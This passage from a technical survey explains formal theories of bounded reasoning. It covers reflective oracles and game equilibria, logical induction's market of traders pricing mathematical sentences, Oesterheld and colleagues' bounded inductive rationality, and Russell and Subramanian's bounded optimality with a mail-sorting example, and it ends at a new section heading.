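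The oracle can avoid the usual paradoxes by answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false, because "yes" would make the program always output 0 and "no" would make it always output 1. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

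In matching pennies, the first player effectively asks the oracle whether the second is more likely than not to choose heads, and chooses heads if the answer is "yes". The second player asks the same about the first and does the opposite. Suppose the first player chose heads more than half the time. The second would then always choose tails, so the first would always choose tails too, a contradiction. Similar reasoning rules out every case except the one where both players choose heads exactly half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, and the players' randomness comes from the oracle.

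The paper proves that a reflective oracle exists, although the general proof does not show how to construct one. It also proves that agents who use the oracle to maximise their expected reward always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

The choice of oracle can therefore decide how a game turns out. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road must each keep left or right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random, and they collide half the time. Each equilibrium is consistent with some reflective oracle, so the theory relies on the oracle to coordinate the drivers.

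The proof assumes that the laws of physics can be written as a program with access to the oracle, and that every player uses the same oracle. It also gives each agent a function that supplies the outcome of every action it might take. Emmy lacks such a function, and assuming one avoids the five-and-ten problem. The agents still know every consequence of their beliefs without having to work them out, so reflective oracles make omniscience consistent in a world with several agents but do not make it less demanding.

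### Learning to predict the other players

An equilibrium describes players who already know one another's strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied whether players could learn these strategies by repeating the same game forever and updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They showed that if each player gives at least some probability to the others' actual strategies, a condition they called a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. But meeting this condition requires a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set, and for over twenty years nobody found a large one.

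In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. They prove that the set includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. Players who start with such beliefs, know the game and can see one another's moves therefore satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. If they play matching pennies and care almost entirely about the current round, they end up choosing heads about half the time.

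In a second result, the players do not know the game, or even that other players exist. If they explore by Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best response to the others tends to 1. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which brings the theory closer to real machines than the original existence proof did, but the theorems give no useful bound on how long the players take to learn.

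Earlier results had suggested that no such set of strategies could exist. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that no set can meet several natural conditions at once. One condition is that, for each random strategy, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the random one makes reasonably often. Nachbar's result doesn't rule out the set used by Wyeth and colleagues, because that set breaks this condition. It contains a strategy that, on move *t*, queries the oracle for what the *t*-th program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set appears on the list of programs, so this strategy disagrees with each of them at some point.

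Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same value. Adding a tiny random amount to each reward almost always makes the two values unequal, so the players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the values are exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but the result then depends on a perfect balance that no physical player could maintain.

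They also admit that the assumption that all the players share one oracle is hard to justify. They suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. For strangers, it takes for granted much of the agreement that we would want a theory of learning to explain. If the two drivers relied on different oracles, one might keep left while the other kept right.

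### Agents that predict their own actions

The players in these theorems still treat their own choices as separate from the world they are learning about. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google remove that separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe and predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent updates its beliefs after both, so its own behaviour can be evidence about the rest of the world.

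This makes a difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent believes its opponent will make the same choice with probability *s*, it expects 3*s* from cooperating and 5 − 4*s* from defecting. Cooperation is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against an exact copy of itself, *s* is 1, so the agent cooperates. Fallenstein's agents would defect even against a copy, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

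Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, which does not include the other player's choice. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule, partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it suits models that predict actions and observations together.

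Solomonoff's weights also give agents a reason to expect some similarity, because they favour universes with shorter programs. A program for a universe with two similar agents can reuse much of its code, so it is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated agents. The paper proves that, under such weights, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment. But this may be far too little information to raise *s* above 71%, and the amount presumably depends on the universal machine that defines the weights.

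Predicting one's own actions does not automatically solve AIXI's problem. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions as well as its observations. This agent is still not among its own hypotheses, and it fails to learn certain sequences of actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues instead propose an alternative to a reflective oracle. They define a predictor that can consider universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and they prove that it exists.

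An agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe. The paper proves that such agents approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This guarantee is limited because those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Under further conditions, the agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities.

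The theory avoids the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem by requiring every action to have some probability after every possible history. A single hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough. But if that is the only hypothesis in which the agent takes the $10, all its weight moves to the random universe when it considers taking the $10, and that universe contains no useful information about banknotes. The formula then gives an answer, but it may be as unreasonable as the one about the cosmic ray.

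Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents could model current AI agents, which also predict sequences of actions and observations. But the theorems about universal agents concern a predictor that considers every computable universe and has unlimited computation, and no trained model comes close to that.

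## Logical induction: a standard for reasoners that never finish deducing

Logical induction is a theory of reasoners that, unlike AIXI and the agents that use reflective oracles, have to wait for calculations to finish and need sensible probabilities for mathematical statements in the meantime. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, define a standard for such reasoners and give an algorithm that meets it. They list 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner, and they designed the algorithm only to satisfy two of them: a program can compute its probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. Ten of the others follow from these two.

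### A market in logical sentences

Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a common set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner sets prices for sentences that may not be on the list yet. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at the prices it sets.

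A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, such as "buy three shares of this sentence and sell two of that one". It must compute its order for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The order can depend on the prices, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market itself. The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at 49 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. If their orders change continuously with the price, there is some price at which they neither buy nor sell.

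### Weakening the Dutch book

Anyone who is not logically omniscient can lose money to a bookmaker who has calculated further, as in the bet on a remote digit of π. By the original Dutch book argument, a rational reasoner must therefore be logically omniscient.

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this demand in two ways. They consider only traders that run in polynomial time, and they let those traders profit as long as the profit stays bounded. A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

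Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then, which is the most it could ever have lost. Every later share costs 50 cents and is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows without limit and the market fails the criterion. If the price instead rises to $1 on day 1,000 and stays there, the trader makes about $500 and then stops gaining, so this trader has not exploited the market, even though the reasoner was extremely slow.

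The definition also has to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. It does this using every assignment of true or false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. Many of these assignments are impossible worlds, like the one where Alice's number is prime. Suppose "*A* or *B*" is a theorem, but neither *A* nor *B* can ever be proved. Ten shares of *A* at 20 cents and ten of *B* at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem is listed, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader that could repeat this purchase forever would exploit the market without learning which sentence was true.

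### Pricing remote digits of π

Let the *n*th sentence claim that digit number 2^*n* of π is a 7. The 50th sentence is about a digit roughly a quadrillion places along. The sentences are quick to write down, but the known ways of finding the digits take about twice as long for each new sentence. Assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no polynomial-time method can pick out a group of them where 7s are more common or less common than that.

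If the price of each new sentence stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share of each. Over 1,000 sentences it would take in $200 and pay out about $100. It would have to cap the number of bets it had open at once, but its profit would still grow without limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could instead spend $50 on shares that paid about $100. Only a price of 10 cents leaves no such opportunity. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 10 cents as *n* grows, even though the deductive process reaches the digit only much later. Once the process reaches it, the price of that sentence moves to zero or $1.

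A bookmaker with enough time to compute each digit could still win every bet, but the criterion excludes this bookmaker because the calculation takes more than polynomial time. Under the new standard, the right price for Savage's bettor is therefore 10 cents, which breaks the ordinary probability axioms and which standard Bayesian theory could not recommend.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

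The algorithm first lists every possible trader by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid order within its time limit, that trader makes no trade that day. Trader *k* joins the market on day *k*, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders on any day.

The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with a budget of $*b* trades like the original, except that the algorithm scales down any order that could take the copy's total losses above $*b*. If a trader exploits the market, its losses are bounded, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original does.

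The algorithm combines all the copies into one firm. It multiplies the orders of trader *k*'s copy with budget *b* by 2^(−*k*−*b*), so the $2 copy of trader 3 trades at 1/32 of its normal size. The scaled budgets of all the copies add up to only $2.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm cannot gain more than 2^(−*n*) dollars from its trades on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous rule for turning a list of prices between zero and $1 into a list in the same range leaves at least one list unchanged. The algorithm's rule raises the price of anything the firm would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell. When the rule leaves the prices unchanged, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to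 these to keep any gain within the 2^(−*n*) limit.

In a simplified example, only two traders bet on the digits of π. The first values a share at 10 cents and orders 100 × (0.10 − *p*) shares of each new sentence, where *p* is the price in dollars. The second values a share at 20 cents and orders 50 × (0.20 − *p*). A negative order is a sale. Their orders cancel at about 13.3 cents, and the first trader sells about 3.3 shares to the second. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the second trader loses about 11 cents per sentence on average. With a budget of $10, it runs out of money after about 90 sentences, and the price then falls to 10 cents.

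The firm's gains over all days add up to less than $1. If one trader could exploit the market, its gains would eventually outweigh the limited losses of all the others, and the firm's gains would grow without limit too. So no trader in the list, which includes every polynomial-time trader, can exploit the market.

### Learning ahead of proof

Most of the other theorems have a similar proof, which describes a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, the price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time.

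The limiting prices are coherent. In the limit, every theorem gets probability 1, every contradiction gets probability 0, and no sentence gets a lower probability than one that implies it. A Bayesian needs this coherence before starting to reason, whereas a logical inductor, which is any reasoner that meets the criterion, only has to approach it. It therefore approaches the weakest kind of logical omniscience, which is knowledge of the theorems of some axioms. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove keep probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

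A program can easily end up giving probability 1 to all the theorems and to nothing else, by giving every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and then switching to 1. The more impressive theorem is about the probabilities before a proof is found. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The only way to prove it for input *n* may be to run the program, which could take far longer than *n* days. Even so, as *n* grows, the price on day *n* of "the output for *n* is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1. The same holds for any series of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Hacking's repair of Bayesian theory had left open what the probabilities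 should be before a proof, and this theorem gives at least a partial answer.

A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related before it learns which are true. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to total about $1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to total about $3, even while nobody can tell which three. Models with impossible worlds can represent Alice's uncertainty, but they allow her to be 90% sure of a sentence and 90% sure of its negation. A logical inductor can make that mistake early on, but if the mistake continued, a trader would profit from it.

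The prices are also well calibrated in the long run. Among sentences priced near 80 cents, about 80% are true, provided that this proportion settles down. It may not settle if, for example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every sentence in a block is true if a remote digit of π chosen for that block is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, but after a block of a million true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences so far have been true. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the average price and the proportion of true sentences repeatedly come close to each other.

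Another theorem shows that logical induction avoids a problem with Bayes' rule, which can never raise a probability of zero. Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms cannot disprove kept falling towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would keep gaining shares that might each pay $1. So the price must stay above some positive level in the long run, even if it was zero for a while. The limiting prices can also be used to predict observations, and they give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it.

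### Programs that never halt, and beliefs about itself

Turing's theorem still applies to logical inductors, but they can make good guesses about whether programs halt. If a polynomial-time method generates a series of programs that all halt, the prices of the claims that they halt approach $1. If the programs never halt and the axioms can prove this, the prices approach zero. If the axioms cannot prove it, the reasoner never becomes certain, but it learns not to expect the programs to halt within any computable number of steps. Similarly, it becomes confident that its own axioms yield no contradiction with a proof shorter than a trillion symbols, or than any other computable length, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

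A logical inductor can also have accurate beliefs about its own prices. The hard case is a sentence such as "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents", with a new version for each day. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no polynomial-time trader can reliably tell which side it is on. A reflective oracle avoids a similar paradox by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor avoids it because its traders have limited precision.

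Another theorem shows that the reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. In the long run, on the assumption that a sentence's price will be above 95 cents at some later date, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95%. Löb's theorem stopped the proof-based designer from trusting a successor with the same axioms, but it does not block this kind of trust, because the reasoner does not have to prove that its later beliefs will be right. The result partly answers the objection that engineers trust machines without proof. But it covers only the reasoner's own later prices, and a designer would also need grounds for trusting a successor that worked differently.

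Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim to have solved everything on their list. It is unclear whether logical induction explains how old evidence can support a new theory, as Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. The list also asks that a reasoner become certain that a claim holds for every number once it has seen every example, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

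### Guarantees without dates

All of these theorems are about the long run, and none gives a date by which the reasoner must have learned anything. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market would still meet the criterion if someone set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days. A logical inductor could therefore price everything at zero for the first trillion years. Even without such changes, the early prices can be nonsense. On day 17, for example, the market might price "*A* and *B*" at 12 cents and *B* alone at 1 cent.

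This makes the criterion an awkward standard for real reasoners, because no finite record of a reasoner's probabilities could show that it had broken the criterion. A tester could still measure how much money simple traders win from a real reasoner, such as a language model, in a fixed number of bets, but the criterion does not determine how much would be too much.

The particular algorithm does have a limit on its losses, set by the traders' weights. The firm can gain at most $1, and the other traders' weighted losses can add at most $2, so the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* can win at most 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. For the $1 copy of trader 100, this is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. A trader that made 10 cents a day from a simple mistake would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach that limit. By contrast, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses about a binary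 sequence whose rule has a complexity of 100 bits. The proof therefore guarantees little, though the algorithm's real losses might be much smaller than the limit, and different weights could lower it.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds its prices by trying one list of prices after another until one works. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^40 lists, and the algorithm has to check each one it tries against up to a million combinations of true and false. A faster search would help, but no logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could work out in advance today's price of "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", and so know whether the sentence was true. The trader could then win at least 50 cents on every bet and wait for each to be settled before making the next, so it would exploit the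 market.

*Logical Induction* calls its algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. The algorithm also has no way of choosing which questions to work on. A person with an hour to decide whether a bridge is safe needs to spend that hour on the bridge, but the algorithm prices whatever sentences its traders trade in. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. The theory therefore cannot be used to determine how far below logical omniscience a real machine must stay.

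In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no program can compute a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic while giving every theorem probability 1. This makes it clearer why the theory had to give up coherence on any particular day. With such a program, one could go through the sentences in order and call each one true or false, always keeping the joint probability of the answers so far positive. The result would be a computable, consistent list of answers to every arithmetical question, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The best available alternative is a limit-computable probability.

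Mercier and colleagues consider that alternative useless in practice, and write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They accept that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but those results usually come with a rate of convergence, so a scientist can judge whether a sample is large enough. Their theorem does not apply to a logical inductor's daily prices, which are computable because they are allowed to be incoherent, but their complaint about missing rates is also a fair criticism of logical induction.

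No finite-time guarantee for logical inductors seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the 2016 theory as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. The theory's main achievement is to show that good reasoning about logic can be defined without omniscience. However, the definition requires good reasoning only in the limit of unlimited time, which real reasoners do not have.

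### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks one of a finite number of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

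The agent compares its choices with a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets. It also requires that if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. Outside those tests, the agent may keep ignoring the hypothesis only if the rewards in the tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

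Suppose that, in each round, the agent can take a known payment *x* or bet on a new remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and correctly predicts a reward of *x*. Another always recommends the digit and predicts 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, they pay 0.5 on average when it tests them, so it has no grounds for ignoring this hypothesis either. The same applies to a prediction of 0.499, and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of *x* and 0.5, and its rewards must match those estimates on average. To do this, it must nearly always bet on the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and take the payment when *x* is above 0.5.

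The approach also avoids some of the problems omniscient agents have in predicting themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and a box that contains 1 if the agent's program takes the certain reward, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that always took the better option would know its choice in advance and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the new standard learns to take the 0.5, because the hypothesis that recommends the 0.5 always predicts correctly and the box is empty whenever the agent picks it.

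The same reasoning applies to a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem, with the $5 note worth 0.5 and the $10 note worth 1. An agent that always took the $5 could not keep estimating its reward at more than 0.5. It would then have to test a hypothesis that recommended the $10 and predicted a reward of 1, and every test would confirm the prediction. The agent would have to start taking the $10, and no spurious proof could prevent this. Because the agent learns this from repeated experience, the solution does not help an agent that faces the choice only once, or one for which a single test would be disastrous.

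Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could do much better on a single decision. They think no general theory can give the best way to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or the right odds for a bet on an open conjecture. Their agents learn to choose well only in the limit. These agents also aim for the highest reward in the current decision and ignore its effects on later ones.

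The paper proves that two such agents playing each other can settle on any combination of strategies, including jointly randomised ones, that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can therefore learn to cooperate, but the theory does not predict that they will.

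## The bounded-optimal agent: the best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality is an ideal for agents that have to act in time, whereas logical induction has no deadlines. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in the class of environments it faces. Which program is best depends on the machine's speed and memory, and an answer that comes too late may be useless.

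### Good enough answers and the cost of thinking

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued that limits on computing power belong among the constraints on a decision, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. His decision-maker looks for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. A house seller, for example, might take the first offer of at least $15,000, raising that figure if good offers come easily and lowering it if they don't. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines out of about 10^24. He also showed how to calculate the best acceptance price for each day, but the seller would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon's main point was that people usually lack such information, including the cost of searching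 further.

In 1971, I. J. Good proposed "type II" rationality as an alternative to ordinary, "type I" rationality, and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". This is hard to fit into standard decision theory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who can turn left, turn right, or sit down and compute which is better. Suppose turning left has an expected value of 5, turning right has 8, and computing first lowers the value of either turn by 1. Computing and then turning right is worth 7, so under the theory the person should turn right at once. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone who would have to compute the 5 and the 8 to know it.

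### Why the definition rates programs

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave the ideal a precise form. Let *M* be a machine, *L* the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments, each with a probability *p*(*E*). Let *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the utility of everything that happens when *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. The value of a program is its expected utility,

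*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ(*E*) *p*(*E*) × *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

and a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

arg max(*l* ∈ *L*) *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

Classical theory also maximises expected utility, but over every possible rule for turning observations into actions, whether or not a machine could follow the rule in time. In a chess tournament, the best rule always plays the best move before the clock runs out. A personal computer running an exhaustive search would eventually find a perfect move, but it would lose on time first. Russell and Subramanian call a program like this calculatively rational, because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started.

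A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must score highest. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions.

Rating programs also changes what counts as a mistake. A chess program may miss a winning move and still be the best program for its machine, if every program that finds the move does worse in other positions. The classical standard counts the missed move as a failure, but the new standard doesn't, because no better program exists for that machine. The same change removes the five-and-ten problem. It also matters in game theory, where limits on the players' memory can make cooperation stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

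### A mail sorter with too little time

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads zip codes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The machine can choose from several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current one using the best answer it has so far, or reject it if it has no answer.

Suppose there are four networks. The quick one takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, the careful one takes 4 seconds and is right 80% of the time, the thorough one takes 8 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and the perfect one takes 20 seconds and is always right. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following 10 seconds, and rejected letters count as failures. The table gives the share of letters each program sorts correctly.

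| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% |
| Thorough | 19% | 57% |
| Careful | 48% | 64% |
| Quick | 54% | 57% |
| Quick, then careful | 64% | 72% |
| Quick, then thorough | 58% | 76% |
| Quick, then careful, then thorough | 64% | 77% |

On the original machine, "quick, then careful" gives an answer after 1 second and a better one after 5. The next letter arrives between those times in 40% of cases and after 5 seconds in 50%, so the program sorts 0.4 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 64% of letters correctly, and no other combination does better. This program has no part in common with the perfect sorter. A copy of the perfect sorter that stops when the next letter arrives sorts nothing, because its network gives no answer until it finishes.

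The best program also depends on how regular the mail is. If a letter arrived exactly every 5 seconds, which is the same average rate, the machine could run the careful network alone and sort 80% correctly. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the most accurate network that finishes in time is always optimal. A single network is also enough if every second of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount. Getting a rough answer first is worthwhile only when the deadline is uncertain.

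They then simulated a sorter with 40 networks. Each program runs a chosen set of these networks in sequence, from least to most accurate. There are 2^40 such programs, or about a trillion, but their method finds the best one in roughly a million steps. When mail arrived at the rate that suited the machine best, about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular.

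The proof shows optimality only among programs that run ready-made networks one after another. A program in which the slower, more accurate network reused the faster one's computations might outperform all of them.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Outside such small examples, the strict definition is hard to use. The best program may change if the machine performs one kind of instruction slightly faster, so a proof that a program is best for one computer may not apply to the next model. Complexity theory avoids this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian introduced a weaker property that takes much the same approach.

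A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every other program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**).

Here *n* measures the complexity of an environment, *V*\* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. The program can match any other program in complex environments if its machine is made faster by some fixed factor. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control when they stop.

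The extra slack allows a program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the mail sorter's case, it runs the quick network twice, then the careful one, then the thorough one. On a machine four times as fast as the original, it has the quick answer after 0.25 seconds, the careful one after 1.5 and the thorough one after 3.5. It never has a worse answer than "quick, then careful" would have on the original machine, whatever the pattern of arrivals.

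A machine four times faster is always enough in this model. For any deadline, the first program in the series that allows at least that much time allows less than twice as much, and all the programs up to and including that one take less than four times the deadline in total. A designer can therefore build one sorter without knowing how the mail will arrive, and combine it with other programs of the same kind. The drawback is that the definition doesn't limit *k*, so a program that needs a machine a billion times faster to match other programs still qualifies, although it is useless on its owner's machine.

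### The regress of deliberation

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. A chess player with five minutes left could spend one minute planning how to use the other four, but could also ask whether planning is worth a whole minute, and so on without end.

Good's type II rationality has trouble with this regress. As Russell and Subramanian interpret it, an agent must choose the best of all the calculations it could do before its time runs out. In chess, the best calculation is the one that leads to the best move, so the agent would have to know the best move to know which calculation to do. The theory counts the time that ordinary thinking takes, but requires the agent to know perfectly, without spending any time, where that thinking would lead. This amounts to logical omniscience about the agent's own thoughts. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good and Simon may have meant to minimise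 the effort of thinking in general, not for each decision separately.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by moving the search from the agent to its designer. A program can include a rule for when to stop thinking, and applying that rule takes time like any other step. The agent never has to prove that the rule is good, because the designer compares whole programs. A program that spends too long planning its calculations gets a lower score. The mail sorter follows a fixed sequence and never decides how long to think.

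The designer now needs the logical omniscience that the agent lacked. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) applies the same approach to probabilities for mathematical statements, looking for the program that gives the most accurate probabilities within a limit on computation. He assumes that the person comparing the programs can do any analysis the comparison requires. He accepts that this is false, but says that allowing for the analyst's own limits would start a regress. The mail sorter's designer needs only about a million steps, but nobody could find the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer by comparing every possible program.

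MacFie also points out that the method makes sense only for a whole class of problems. If the only question is whether 1,022,117 is prime, the best program prints "no" without doing any arithmetic. Judging programs by their worst case also fails, because a program that always answers 50% would then be optimal unless some feasible program could solve the problem exactly. The designer has to choose a set of questions and decide how likely each one is, and this choice affects the result much as the choice of universal machine affects AIXI.

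With such a class, the theory at least defines what Alice should aim for. Suppose she faces random numbers near a million and has time for 25 divisions. She could try the primes below 100, as before, but a test based on powers of 2 would use the divisions better. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Alice can find this remainder with about 20 squarings and at most one division after each, and only 245 composite numbers below a million pass the test. Her number, 1,022,117, fails it. Stopping a complete search for factors after 25 divisions is therefore far from the best use of them, just as the truncated perfect sorter was a poor use of the sorting machine.

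### Resource-rational analysis in psychology

Psychologists use a similar idea, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call resource-rational analysis, to explain how people think. The researcher describes a problem the mind has to solve, lists the procedures the mind might use and how much time or effort each takes, and works out which procedure gives the best results once that time or effort is counted against it. The researcher then compares this prediction with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

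One application is to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to the number they started from. Suppose someone's first guess is 80 units too low, each step of thought halves the error, and each unit of error costs 1 cent. The first step saves 40 cents, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. If each step takes effort worth 6 cents, the best policy is to stop after three steps, with the estimate still 10 units too low. Such a bias can therefore come from a sensible use of limited time. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues found that people's estimates stayed closer to the starting number when time was expensive and moved further from it when errors were, as the theory predicts.

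Critics object that a researcher who is free to choose the costs can make any behaviour look optimal. In the example, a cost of between 10 and 20 cents per step explains why the person stops 20 units short, and a cost of between 20 and 40 cents would explain stopping 40 units short. The researcher could even explain a completely foolish procedure by supposing that every alternative takes enormous effort.

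This is a fair criticism of any study that fits the costs to the behaviour it is trying to explain. It is weaker when something other than that behaviour determines the costs. If a person's stopping point implies a cost of 6 cents per step, the same figure predicts that they will take one more step when the penalty for errors doubles, and that prediction can be wrong. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, says that the conclusions of such a theory describe the best an agent can do, given what counts as doing well and what limits its capacities. A wrong prediction may therefore show only that the researcher was wrong about the limits, so a single experiment rarely refutes the general claim that people use their resources well.

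### Predicting an unknown machine

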